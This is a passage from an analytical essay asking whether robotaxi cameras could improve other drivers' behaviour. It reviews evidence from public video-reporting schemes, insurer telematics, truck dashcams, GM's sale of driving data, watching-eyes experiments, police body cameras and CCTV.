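Most British police forces let people upload video of bad driving, usually through a scheme called Operation Snap. The insurance comparison site Confused.com asked the forces for their figures and counted 232,709 submissions from January 2022 to May 2025 (*Vigilant road users capture over 230,000 dangerous driving offences for UK police*, 2025). Between 2022 and 2024, 29% of submissions led to a warning, 18% to a fine, 14% to a driving course and 5% to court. About a third evidently led to none of these.

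Fines rose nearly fivefold, from 2,464 in 2022 to 11,629 in 2024, though Confused.com mistakenly gives the increase as 79%. Reports rose by only 55%, so a driver who was filmed and reported in 2024 was about three times as likely to be fined as one in 2022.

The number of public reports is a poor measure of how people drive. It depends on how many people have cameras, know about the scheme and take the trouble to use it, so reports could double even while driving improved. A fixed camera, by contrast, watches the same spot all day, so a fall in its tickets suggests that fewer people are offending there.

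Operation Snap can't have deterred the many drivers who have never heard of it. In Confused.com's survey of 2,000 UK drivers, 73% were unaware of the scheme. It could still deter drivers who have received a penalty, but nobody seems to have published a controlled study of whether they drive better afterwards, or of whether driving improves where police act on more reports.

The most common outcome is a warning letter. *Enveloping the research evidence*, by Savigar-Shaw and Wells, reviews the evidence on such letters in road policing, which is mixed. One early study associated warning letters with fewer later collisions but not with fewer convictions, and another found that mailed safety material made no difference. More recently, letters based on behavioural research worked better than ordinary ones for speeding drivers over 25, but these came with a formal penalty. Savigar-Shaw and Wells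 suggest that letters should tell drivers how many people might report them, since public reporting makes "every car a potential cop car". This would make drivers think they are more likely to be caught, for only the cost of postage.

### Missing the 14-day deadline

West Midlands Police missed the 14-day deadline for warning drivers of a prosecution in 65% of the 2,017 reports it received in April 2025, road.cc found. Only 12 of those 1,321 cases missed the deadline because the person reporting had sent the video too late. The force issued 226 fines that month and took 24 drivers to court.

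The force had said in 2023 that a report took an average of 60 minutes from receipt to conclusion, and that three support staff did the reviews. At that rate, 2,017 reports would take 2,017 hours. Three people each working 150 hours a month would have 450 hours between them, so the force would have needed 13 or 14 people.

West Midlands Police (2026) counted 1,311 late cases in April, by far the most of any month that year. It counted between 329 and 396 in each of the next three months, and no more than 33 a month from August to December. Chief Superintendent Andy Parsons told road.cc that traffic officers had begun helping to review the videos, which may explain the fall. A force can evidently clear a backlog of this size, but the drivers in the missed April cases had already escaped prosecution. Those who got no letter never learned that anyone had reported them, so the reports could not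 have changed their driving.

What happens to a report depends heavily on where the offence took place.

| Police force | Reports | Share with no action |
|---|---|---|
| West Midlands, April 2025 | 2,017 | 73% |
| Devon and Cornwall, 2025 | 7,127 | 55% |
| Avon and Somerset, 2025, cyclists' reports only | 7,674 | 11% |

The main reason for taking no action was a missed deadline in the West Midlands and video that showed no offence in Devon and Cornwall (Devon & Cornwall Police, 2026). Road.cc reported that Avon and Somerset acted on nearly all the cyclists' reports, but mostly by sending warning letters. Only about one in five reports led to a notice of intended prosecution. A robotaxi company that sent the same videos to all three forces would probably get very different results.

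### South Korea's motorcycle reporters

South Korea is the only one of these countries where someone has publicly claimed that reporting has saved lives. In May 2020, as food deliveries boomed during the pandemic, the Korea Transportation Safety Authority began paying the public to report motorcyclists for six offences, including running red lights, riding on sidewalks and not wearing a helmet. Asia Business Daily's *'Traffic Safety Reporting Team' Implemented for 3 Years* reports that in one year, 4,247 people took part and earned a total of 1.12 billion won, a little under a million dollars. The limit of 20 cases a month presumably applies to the rewards, since the top 100 reporters averaged 705 reports a year and one person sent 2,994.

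The authority says that motorcycle deaths in red-light crashes fell by 36%, from 106 in 2019 to 68 in 2021. Total motorcycle deaths fell by only 8%, from 498 to 459, and red-light crashes accounted for 38 of the 39 fewer deaths. Running red lights was also the offence that people reported most, making up 48.5% of reports. Both facts fit the authority's explanation, and a drop from 106 to 68 is larger than chance alone would usually produce.

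But the scheme covered other dangerous offences, and deaths outside the red-light category did not fall overall. The article reports a 28% fall in deaths from crossing the centre line, but it repeats the red-light figures as evidence, apparently by mistake. If centre-line deaths did fall, deaths from other causes must have risen by about as much.

The comparison also uses only one year before the scheme, and 2019 may have been unusually bad for red-light crashes. The pandemic changed how much people drove and how many meals they ordered. The claim is therefore plausible but unproven. A better test would compare the trend in red-light deaths among motorcyclists with the trend among car drivers over several years, since nobody was paying for reports about cars.

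### The KAIST trial

Reporting other people may affect the person who does it. In *Facilitating Pervasive Community Policing on the Road with Mobile Roadwatch*, Park, Ilincai and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, gave 23 people at a large university a phone app that worked like a dashcam. The trial ran for two weeks in 2016. When drivers saw an offence, they tapped the screen, and the app saved the previous 15 seconds of video and the next 10. They could later send the clip as a report, which the researchers passed on to the authorities.

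The participants saved 355 clips but reported only 56. Sometimes the plate was unreadable, or the offence, such as an illegal U-turn on an empty road, looked trivial on a second viewing. Some participants feared that the offender would work out who had reported them and retaliate.

Most participants said they had started to drive more lawfully themselves. They gave an average of 5.9 out of 7 when asked whether they had become more law-abiding during the trial, and almost the same when asked whether the chance of being filmed by other drivers affected how well they obeyed the law. One participant had stopped making an illegal U-turn that "everyone" made at one spot.

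This is the most direct evidence that public reporting can improve driving, but it is weak. The study had no control group and didn't measure how participants drove, and people who know that researchers are interested in road safety may exaggerate how careful they have become. Park and colleagues say that confirming the effect would take a longer, controlled experiment.

Participants gave two explanations for the change. Some felt that they couldn't break the rules while reporting others for it, which wouldn't apply to a robotaxi because it has no human driver. Others had become more aware that someone might film them, and robotaxis could have the same effect on the drivers around them. Park and colleagues suggest putting stickers on reporters' cars to remind other drivers, though a Waymo is already easy to recognize without one.

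The participants also had mixed feelings about the penalties. Of the 16 who heard what had happened to the drivers they reported, seven felt some regret and five were pleased that the offender had got what they deserved. One worried that the driver might normally be a good one who had made a mistake. These second thoughts are probably one reason people don't report everything they see. A robotaxi set up to report offences would report every one it detected, unless the operator programmed a threshold into it.

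### Neighbours with cameras

Some people also report other road users without hesitation. Police in Changhua County, Taiwan, received 76,510 reports of traffic offences in the first eight months of 2025, according to FTV News' *Single resident reports 2,800 traffic violations in Changhua* (2025). One person sent more than 2,800 of them, or about 12 a day, for no reward. The most commonly reported offence was failing to use a turn signal properly.

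Taiwan had already tried to limit reporting. From April 2022, the public could report only 46 types of offence, and the authorities could issue only one ticket for violations by the same vehicle within six minutes or one block (Taichung City Government). The list still included dangerous offences such as running a red light (Taipei Times, 2021). In March 2024, road-safety activists protested in seven cities and counties against plans to ease the penalties for minor offences (Focus Taiwan, *Flash mob protesters across Taiwan object traffic act amendment*, 2024). The next month, the transport minister announced that people would no longer be able to report offences with a maximum fine of NT$1,200 (about US$40) or less (TVBS News, *Taiwan to halt public reporting of minor traffic violations*, 2024).

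The limits didn't end the disputes. FTV News' *Taichung driver gets 13 tickets in 42 seconds* (2026) describes a man who said he crossed the centre line because parked cars left him no choice. His fines totalled NT$13,800, and the police said they would ask whether the tickets were valid. A robotaxi that followed the same bad driver for a mile could record a similar series of offences, so any scheme would need a rule for when several offences count as one.

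Some people who file reports are pursuing a neighbour. A man in Changhua got 45 tickets in about a month for failing to signal as he turned into the alley where he lived. The neighbour's security cameras constantly filmed the alley and the man's door and yard. The Taichung High Administrative Court cancelled all 45 tickets because it considered the long-term surveillance a bigger problem than the offences (Taipei Times, 2026). SETN's *單月狂檢舉89次！惡鄰架電眼針對性追殺 法官被惹毛判罰單全作廢* (November 2026) describes a similar case in Tainan, where a neighbour filed 89 reports in a month and the court cancelled 17 tickets for turns beside farmland where nobody was in danger.

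In South Korea, people sent 12.4 million reports through a government app in 2024, up from 227,000 in 2017, although these include reports of illegal parking and dumped rubbish. Asia Business Daily's *Safe Society vs. Surveillance Society* describes YouTubers who film themselves reporting misuse of disabled parking permits and get 200,000 to 300,000 views a video. Heo Changduk, a sociologist at Yeungnam University, accepts that reporting can prevent danger but fears that it could deplete the tolerance and trust society depends on if people use it for revenge.

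A robotaxi operator would have less reason than these reporters to single out a neighbour or perform for an audience. But a driver fined NT$1,200 for a harmless turn may resent a company's report just as much. Savigar-Shaw and Wells note that people often question the motives and credibility of volunteers who report drivers, and that people are more likely to obey the law when they think the police have treated them fairly. If drivers thought robotaxi companies were reporting them for profit, some might be less willing to obey the law when no robotaxi was around.

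### What police review can filter

The usual reply to these worries is that the police check each report and reject the bad ones. Devon and Cornwall Police took no action on 3,940 of its 7,127 reports in 2025, and Changhua's police rejected about 29% of theirs.

Police review works well against reports of things that aren't offences, but less well against true reports that are petty or malicious. The police issued all 45 tickets to the man in Changhua before a court cancelled them. Police can also miss context. FTV News' *Driver protests fine for swerving to avoid pedestrian on narrow roadway* (2026) describes a driver in Taichung who got a ticket for touching the centre line while giving a pedestrian room, after the driver behind reported it. A wider view from a robotaxi's cameras might have helped that driver, if the operator had sent it.

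Reviewing footage also takes staff, and police forces assign few people to it. North Yorkshire Police had the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees processing Operation Snap reports in 2025. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robotaxis would produce about 157,000 usable recordings a week. In ten or eleven days, it would produce more than British forces received from the public in more than three years. At the West Midlands average of an hour per report, the police would need about 4,200 full-time staff to review them.

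The operator could do much of the filtering itself and send the police only the worst cases, perhaps a few hundred a week. The police could handle that number, and few people would object to fines for drivers who had nearly killed someone. Ordinary offenders, however, would still have little to fear.

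## Monitoring by insurers and employers

Police could act on only a small share of what a robotaxi fleet recorded, but an insurer can raise a driver's premium without a prosecutor or a court. Many insurers already use telematics, which records a customer's speed, braking, location and similar data through a phone, the car itself or a plug-in device. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) notes that by 2017, insurers serving more than 60% of the American car insurance market offered some form of it. Some trucking companies also film their own drivers. Studies of both practices have found safer driving. But these drivers knew about the monitoring, and they got discounts or advice that a passing robotaxi wouldn't give them.

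### Two ways a recording reaches an insurer

An insurer can use a recording as evidence of who caused a crash, or as data for setting a premium. So far, insurers seem to use driverless-car footage of other drivers only as evidence of fault. When someone hits a Waymo, the operator has video of the crash and a financial reason to show it to the other driver's insurer. Trucking companies also benefit from their cameras. The Transportation Research Board, an American research organisation, describes one that gained "liability advantages" after crashes. Video from a passing robotaxi could also settle a dispute between two other drivers, like the one that led the Los Angeles columnist to want a dashcam, though the insurers might need a subpoena to get it.

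At the insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied, a recent claim raised the price at renewal by 10% to 50%. The average customer paid $380 for six months of liability cover, so the increase would be $38 to $190. Switching insurers may not help, because the claim goes into industry databases. But a driver who causes a crash usually pays more with or without video. Footage affects the price mainly when the driver denies fault or flees, and it makes no difference to the truck driver in Phoenix because that driver hit nobody.

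An insurer could charge that driver more only if it used the footage to set premiums and someone matched the truck's plate to a policy. Insurers know which vehicles they cover, but not always who was driving, as with a family that has three drivers and two cars. Jin and Vasserman avoided this problem by studying only policies with one driver and one car.

The insurer would also need permission to use the information. American insurers generally calculate a price like this:

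$$p = \text{base rate} \times \text{driver} \times \text{vehicle} \times \text{location} \times \text{record} \times \text{coverage} + \text{loading}$$

The record factor covers past accidents, traffic violations and financial troubles such as bankruptcy, and the loading covers overheads and profit. A conviction for running a red light can therefore already raise a premium, whoever supplied the video. An unproven sighting by a robotaxi would probably need its own factor. In almost every state, the insurer would have to publish the rule, and regulators could use claims data to check whether drivers with more sightings crash more. California doesn't let insurers use driving-behaviour data to set rates, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement With GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* (2026). By Bloomberg's estimates, about half of Waymo's cars are in California.

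A fair premium would have to depend on how often a person drives badly, not on how often a robotaxi sees them. Suppose a fleet records five offences each by two drivers, but has seen one of them 50 times and the other 1,000 times. The first is a much worse driver, but an insurer can know that only if the operator logs every sighting, including those without an offence. In the earlier example of 1,000 robotaxis, about 3.3% of the street is in view at any moment, so someone who drives for an hour a day would be in view for about two minutes a day, or six hours over half a year. That might well be enough to rate a driver, but logging these sightings would also give the operator a partial record of where the car had been.

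Drivers would also need a way to dispute a sighting. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see and challenge the reports that data companies compile about them for insurers. The Act would probably cover sightings that an operator sold through such a company, but it is less clear whether it would cover those supplied directly to an insurer. In either case, a driver accused of running a red light would want to see the video, and the operator might have deleted it before the insurance renewal notice arrived.

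### An insurer that tracked its customers

The best evidence that monitoring by an insurer makes people drive more safely comes from Jin and Vasserman's study of more than a million customers of a large American insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. New customers could volunteer to plug a device into their car for up to six months. The device recorded how far, how fast and how late at night they drove, and how often they braked hard.

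Volunteers got an average of 4.6% off their first premium just for joining. Their driving then determined a further discount, typically around 7%, on later premiums. During the trial, the insurer posted details of their trips online and sent them reminders, and the device beeped when it recorded something that would count against them.

Jin and Vasserman used a difference-in-differences design, like the study of New York's speed cameras. They compared the change in volunteers' claims after monitoring ended with the change in other customers' claims. Comparing volunteers' claims directly with everyone else's would exaggerate the effect of monitoring, because careful drivers have more to gain from volunteering. The insurer had no claims data from before people became customers, so the researchers could measure only the change after the device was removed.

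The simplest version of their analysis gives these rates of liability claims, which cover harm to others in crashes that were at least partly the customer's fault.

| Customers | Claims per 1,000 in first six months | Claims per 1,000 in each later six months |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, monitored only at first | 32 | 39 |
| Never monitored | 45 | 44 |

Volunteers' claims rose by 7 per 1,000 after monitoring ended, while other customers' claims fell by 1, so the estimated effect is 8. Adjusting for age, vehicle, driving record and other differences raises it to 9, which means that volunteers made 23% fewer claims during the monitored period than after it. But the device was in the car for an average of only 142 days out of about 182. Scaling up to a full six months gives

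$$\frac{23\%}{142/182} \approx 29.5\%$$

which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 30%.

The table also shows that safer drivers were more likely to volunteer. After the device was removed, volunteers still made 39 claims per 1,000, against 44 for other customers. In the first six months, after the same adjustments, volunteers made 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than other customers. Nine of the 14, or 64%, were due to a change in how they drove, and the other five to their already being safer drivers.

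To check whether something else had raised volunteers' claims in the second period, Jin and Vasserman repeated the comparison for later periods, when nobody was monitored, and found no difference in trend between the two groups. They also checked whether drivers were dropping out after crashes, which would have made those who finished look safer. About 27% of those who started dropped out, but only 13 of more than 10,000 claims came within a week of a driver dropping out.

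The improvement disappeared once monitoring ended, and Jin and Vasserman found no sign that volunteers had learned to be safer drivers. The volunteers evidently drove more carefully only while it counted towards a discount. Their scores still predicted how they would drive afterwards. A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims in the next six months, so risky drivers had not hidden their risk by temporarily driving better.

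This is stronger evidence of safer driving than a fall in tickets, because it counts crashes serious enough for a claim. The study focused on claims involving someone else, which are harder to leave unreported than a scrape against a wall. But it can't separate the effect of the discount from the effect of being watched, because the drivers always had both.

### Hard braking and money

*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) examined driving directly, using daily data from a similar programme at a major American insurer. After six months, volunteers braked hard 21% fewer times a day. They drove about as far as before, so the drop wasn't just due to driving less. The device warned them as soon as they braked hard, and the insurer emailed them a weekly report.

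Volunteers improved more in states with no-fault insurance, where each driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash. Premiums are typically higher in those states, so the same percentage discount is worth more. Soleymanian and colleagues conclude that both money and feedback contributed to the change, though no-fault states may differ in other ways. Younger drivers improved faster than older ones, and women improved more than men.

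The 21% figure is weaker evidence than Jin and Vasserman's, because only customers with a device produced braking data. The study therefore had no comparison group and could not have measured any improvement that began as soon as the device was installed. The two studies also may not be fully independent, since neither names its insurer, their dates overlap, and the programmes look very similar.

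In both programmes, customers mostly stood to gain. The insurer in the braking study never raised anyone's rates because of the data, and it gave volunteers permanent discounts averaging 12%. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study could add a surcharge but rarely did. Neither study shows how drivers would respond to a scheme that could only cost them money.

### Cameras in trucks

Truck drivers have less choice about being monitored than insurance customers do, and their employers often use video. Their situation is therefore somewhat more like that of drivers near a robotaxi, although a truck driver's camera is in the driver's own cab.

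Hickman, Hanowski and Ajayi's *Evaluation of an Onboard Safety Monitoring Device in Commercial Vehicle Operations* followed drivers at two American trucking companies for 17 weeks. Each truck had a device that filmed the driver and the road ahead, and saved 12 seconds of video after any sudden movement. For the first four weeks, the device's warning light was off, and managers couldn't see the videos unless there was a crash. For the next 13 weeks, the light came on whenever the device saved a video, and managers went through the more serious incidents with the drivers.

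Incidents per 10,000 miles fell from 1.9 to 1.2 (37%) at one company and from 4.0 to 1.9 (52%) at the other. The drivers knew throughout that the device was filming them, so the cameras alone don't explain the fall. People tend to react most to a camera when it is new. If these drivers were especially careful in the first few weeks, the feedback helped more than these figures show.

The study was small, though, with 36 drivers finishing at one company and 41 at the other, and it had no comparison group. Its statistical tests assumed that feedback couldn't make driving worse. Without that assumption, the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance would be about 10% at the first company and 7% at the second, so neither result would meet the usual 5% standard.

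A drop in recorded incidents can also be misleading. Drivers learn to "drive softer", as Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016) put it in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*. A driver who brakes gently will set off the camera less often but may still text at the wheel.

Bell and colleagues, most of them at the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ran a larger and better trial with 315 vehicles at 20 sites belonging to an oil and gas services company and a delivery company. Every vehicle had a camera. One group of sites had warning lights in the cab, followed by lights plus coaching from a supervisor. A second group had these two treatments in the opposite order, and a third had neither.

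The camera supplier's staff scored a random sample of videos without knowing which would show bad driving. A video counted as serious if it showed something like texting or driving the wrong way, or several lesser faults together. The odds ratios below compare how much the odds of a serious video fell in each case. A ratio of 0.52 means the odds ended at about half what they would have been if they had changed only as much as in the comparison group.

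| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lights alone, against cameras without individual feedback | 0.86 | 0.51 to 1.43 |
| Lights and coaching, against cameras without individual feedback | 0.52 | 0.33 to 0.82 |
| Lights and coaching, against lights alone | 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.86 |

Coaching clearly reduced risky driving. Lights alone had no clear effect, although the confidence interval is too wide to rule out a useful one. Risky driving also declined in the group without individual feedback, but that doesn't prove that the cameras caused the decline, because those sites still displayed a weekly graph of their drivers' overall safety and no group went without cameras.

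Coached drivers also kept their lower rate of risky driving for about three months after the feedback stopped, according to NIOSH's *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*. This seems to conflict with Jin and Vasserman's finding that drivers returned to their old habits. A conversation about a video may change habits more effectively than a beep does. Or the truck drivers may have expected the coaching to start again because the cameras were still in their trucks, whereas the insurance customers had sent their devices back.

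The trial has limits too. The researchers randomly assigned sites at only one of the two companies. The supplier didn't score collisions because it was worried about liability, so the results cover risky driving but not crashes. The researchers also had to leave out 16% of the sampled videos because something blocked the camera's view.

### What feedback adds to a camera

A supervisor can show a driver exactly what went wrong soon after it happened, and has the authority to make the driver take notice. Timing seems to matter. Coaching worked better within a week of the incident in a later study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, according to Truck Drivers US's *How Effective Are In-Cab Monitoring and Coaching Systems?*. Immediate feedback also worked better in the driving-simulator experiment with speed cameras.

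Parents can also act as supervisors. Hickman and colleagues describe a study of new teenage drivers whose cars had similar cameras. The teenagers and their parents got videos of risky incidents and a report card. Incidents fell from 8.6 to 2.1 per 1,000 miles over 18 weeks, though beginners would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

Feedback through a premium would be much slower. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied set prices every six months, so a driver recorded running a red light just after a renewal would not learn of it for almost half a year. By then, the price might also have changed for other reasons, with the red light accounting for only a small part of it, and the driver might not know that a robotaxi had been there. A letter with a link to the video would work better, because the driver would learn what the robotaxi had recorded and that they could be recorded again.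 The insurer or operator would have to send it to the right person within days.

One advantage of video over a plug-in device is that it may show why a driver braked hard. NIOSH points out that hard braking may be the safest thing a driver can do if it avoids a crash. The device records only the sudden stop, but a robotaxi might also film the child who ran into the road.

### Why the results may not carry over

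Jin and Vasserman's results apply only to people who agreed to monitoring, and in most places and years only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme. Even if monitoring cut their claims by 30%, it would have cut the insurer's total claims from new customers by less than 6%, and only for six months. The average customer would have paid an estimated $93 to avoid monitoring, because of the loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully or both, though safer drivers minded it less.

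A robotaxi would also film people who refused monitoring. They may include many of the drivers who most need to improve, which is an argument for using the robotaxi's recordings. But Jin and Vasserman suspect that people who refused are less able to change how they drive. If so, the effect on the whole population would be below 30% even if a robotaxi followed every driver all day.

No robotaxi fleet could do that. The insurance device was in the car on every trip, so a volunteer who wanted the discount had to drive carefully all the time. A driver worried about robotaxis needs to be careful only near one, which would be about two minutes per hour of driving in the example above.

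Discounts also make monitoring easier to accept. A volunteer who drove well for six months earned one. A robotaxi operator that reported only offences would give careful drivers no reward, and to report good driving as well, it would have to track everyone. An insurer could offer a discount to customers who agreed to let robotaxis report on them, but the worst drivers would have little reason to accept.

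### How General Motors' driving data reached insurers

General Motors allegedly let insurers see how its customers drove without their clear consent. Between 2016 and 2024 it enrolled millions of people in its Smart Driver programme, which it promoted as a way to become a safer driver. According to Quartz (2026), the company said in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving data and would disclose it for insurance only at a customer's direction.

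In 2020 GM allegedly began selling the data to the data brokers LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics. It earned about $20 million from the sales, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney. Techdirt's *Auto Makers Are Selling Data On Your Driving Habits To Your Insurer* reports that LexisNexis turned carmakers' data into "risk scores" for insurers. The insurers allegedly used GM's data to set rates and sometimes to raise them (Stempel, 2026, *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Privacy Claims*).

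*GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that most people in GM's programme agreed to join at a dealership while buying a car, and that many later said staff had pressured them. Dealership employees allegedly got bonuses for enrolling customers. Insurers could see when each trip began and ended, how often the driver braked or accelerated quickly, and whether the car had gone over the speed limit. GM also wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that it wasn't monitoring them. It later removed them from the programme without telling them, but allegedly left the data it had already sold with the brokers and insurers.

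GM ended its Smart Driver program in 2024 after the New York Times reported on it. The Federal Trade Commission approved a final order against the company in January 2026. Under the order, GM may not give driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies, which include brokers who compile reports for insurers, for five years. For 20 years, it must get customers' express consent before collecting or sharing such data, except in a few cases such as emergencies, and must let customers see their data and ask for its deletion.

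Trade associations for insurers and data companies asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. They argued that it would harm consumers and competition and deprive drivers of their rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The FTC (2026) replied that GM had misled its customers about who would get the data, and that customers who wanted a discount could still send the data straight to their insurers through an app or device.

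In May 2026 GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million for selling drivers' data, the largest penalty so far under the state's consumer privacy law, although Loeb & Loeb think that drivers there probably escaped the rate increases reported elsewhere, because California insurers can't base rates on driving behaviour. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that in October GM agreed to pay another $220 million to 35 other states and the District of Columbia, over data from nearly 10.3 million drivers. A separate case in Texas continues. The two settlements come to more than 11 times what GM reportedly earned from the data, so another company would think the risk worth taking only if it expected much higher revenue or a very small chance of being caught.

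The sales to insurers can hardly have deterred bad driving, because most drivers didn't know about them. Cambridge Mobile Telematics' *Stop Covert Data Collection for Better Consumer Trust and Road Safety* argues that people can't improve their driving in response to premiums if they don't know that the two are linked. The company has an interest in this argument because it sells opt-in monitoring to insurers, but deterrence theory leads to the same conclusion.

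A robotaxi operator that sold sightings of other drivers could avoid this problem by publicising the scheme, but it couldn't easily get those drivers' consent. GM had a contract with its customers and could have asked them properly. A Waymo passes thousands of drivers who have no relationship with the company and no way to opt out except by staying off the road. The GM orders don't bind Waymo, but if regulators applied the same standard of express consent to robotaxi footage, an operator could hardly sell it for setting premiums. It could still use video of a crash to show who was at fault.

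## Recording without a penalty

A Waymo will probably film any driver who runs a red light in front of it, but almost certainly nobody will fine the driver. If people still drive better near the car, they are either overestimating the chance of a penalty or responding to being watched, which is called the observer effect. Researchers have looked for this effect using pictures of eyes, police body cameras and public CCTV, with mixed results. The results are least encouraging for cameras whose footage nobody watches.

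### Eyes above a coffee counter

A picture of eyes can't report anyone. Fox (2018) points out in *Does Technological Surveillance Change Behavior?* that researchers can therefore use such pictures to study the feeling of being watched separately from deterrence, which is difficult with a working camera.

The best-known experiment took place at the University of Newcastle, where 48 members of the psychology division paid for tea and coffee through an honesty box. For ten weeks, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, changed the picture above the price list every week, alternating between a pair of eyes and flowers. The layout of the room made it unlikely that anyone would notice if a person didn't pay. To allow for busy weeks, the researchers divided the takings by the amount of milk used.

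For each litre of milk used, people paid 42p in the weeks with eyes and 15p in the weeks with flowers. Takings rose with every change from flowers to eyes and fell with every change back. If the pictures made no difference and the weeks were independent, this pattern would occur about 1.4% of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. Most drinks apparently went unpaid even in the weeks with eyes, since a litre of milk is enough for perhaps 30 cups of tea, which should have brought in £9 at 30p each.

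Many similar experiments followed, and some failed. SPSP's *Can Images of Watching Eyes Increase Generosity?*, by the psychologist Stefanie Northover, describes two meta-analyses. One pooled 26 experiments on how much money people gave away, with 2,732 participants, and the other pooled 27 experiments on whether people gave anything at all, with 19,512 participants. Neither found a significant effect. Northover was also wary of the exceptions proposed in individual studies, one of which found that eyes worked only when few people were around and another only when many were.

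Daniel Nettle, one of the coffee-room researchers, replied that these meta-analyses had tested something else, because people in most of the experiments knew they were taking part in a study. They already felt watched, and many were generous without any pictures of eyes. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) expects the pictures to work when people are going about their normal lives, few real people are watching, and good behaviour is already rare. He cites successful experiments in such conditions on donations in a Japanese tavern and dog fouling in Britain.

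Nettle also wrote that he knew of no attempt to repeat the coffee-room experiment directly. But Carbon and Hesslinger (2011), in *Bateson et al.'s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*, had reanalysed it and tried to replicate its results, but could not clearly confirm them. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, reported another failed replication.

Driving badly is more like littering than like failing to give to charity, so the research on antisocial behaviour is more relevant. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that pictures of eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%. They contrast this with a 16% fall in crime from CCTV. The comparison makes the pictures look too effective, because someone who drops less litter on one occasion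 gives up much less than a car thief who stays away for a year.

The largest meta-analysis, *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), collected 216 results from 91 articles and found a small but significant effect. If half of a group would do the right thing without eye cues, about 56% would do it with them. The effect did not differ significantly between types of behaviour or experiment. This is some evidence against both Nettle's explanation and the idea that eyes work especially well on bad behaviour, though a real difference could be hard to detect when the studies vary so much.

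A driver on an ordinary street meets Nettle's conditions fairly well, since the driver isn't in an experiment and speeding is common. But a robotaxi's sensors don't look like eyes, and a small effect from a pair of eyes at reading distance gives little reason to expect a large one from a spinning lidar two lanes away.

### Body cameras in Rialto and Washington

The Los Angeles Times columnist who hoped that a dashcam would improve other people's driving relied partly on the police body-camera study in Rialto, California. A body-camera recording can end an officer's career, but most recordings lead to nothing, so the officers' position is somewhat like that of a driver filmed by a robotaxi.

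For *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland randomly assigned 988 police shifts, over 12 months from February 2012, to be worked with or without cameras. Officers wore cameras and told people that they were recording on 489 shifts, and wore no cameras on the other 499. They used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without.

The rate without cameras was 2.08 times the rate with them, but with only 25 incidents, the 95% confidence interval (0.91 to 4.78) just includes the possibility of no effect. A second calculation, based on the number of contacts with the public, gave a significant difference.

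Complaints against officers fell even more, from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. But two of the three came from shifts with cameras and one from a shift without, so comparing the randomly assigned shifts provides no evidence that the cameras caused the fall.

Force also fell by about half on the shifts without cameras. Officers used it 17 times on those shifts, compared with 67 times in the whole previous year, or about 34 times per half year's worth of shifts. All 54 front-line officers worked both kinds of shift, so they may have carried better habits from the camera shifts to the others. If so, comparing the two kinds of shift understates the cameras' effect. Or something else may have changed in the department, whose chief was one of the study's authors.

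Washington, DC, ran a much larger trial and assigned cameras to officers instead of shifts. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, compared 1,189 officers with cameras to 1,035 without them for at least seven months. The officers largely kept to their assignments. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for those without.

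The cameras made no detectable difference. Officers with cameras used force slightly more often, by 74 incidents per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87. The true effect could plausibly range from 97 fewer incidents to 245 more. Complaints and arrests for disorderly conduct didn't change significantly either, and none of the city's seven police districts showed an effect.

Yokum and colleagues considered several explanations for why they found no effect. Officers and the public may stop noticing the cameras, or may not think about them in tense moments. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, which could have hidden an effect, but probably not a large one, because neither group's behaviour changed after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones and CCTV may also have already made everyone feel watched. The researchers tested that idea by analysing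 only data from night-time, when fewer other cameras are around, and still found no effect.

Rialto's result may partly be luck, but its officers were also told to film every encounter and to say they were filming. Later research suggests that such rules may matter. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, a review of 30 studies found that body cameras may not substantially affect most behaviour by officers or the public, but may reduce force where officers have less freedom to switch them off. Drivers can't switch off a robotaxi's cameras, but they have little reason to fear them while nobody looks at the pictures.

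### CCTV that nobody is watching

Public CCTV has a longer record. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, reviewed 40 years of research and combined 76 evaluations. Each compared crime before and after in an area with cameras and an area without them. They expressed the result as a relative effect size:

$$\text{RES} = \frac{C_{\text{before}} \times N_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{after}} \times N_{\text{before}}}$$

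Here $C$ is the number of crimes in the area that got cameras and $N$ the number in the other area. If crimes fall from 100 to 80 in the area with cameras and from 100 to 91 in the other, the result is about 1.14, the review's average. That means about 12% less crime than expected without cameras.

The *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) gives the detailed results. The last column below shows each one converted in the same way.

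| Type of scheme or crime | Evaluations | RES (95% confidence interval) | Change in crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 1.59 (1.05–2.39) | −37% |
| Drug crime | 6 | 1.25 (1.01–1.55) | −20% |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 1.16 (1.02–1.34) | −14% |
| Property crime | 22 | 1.16 (1.02–1.32) | −14% |
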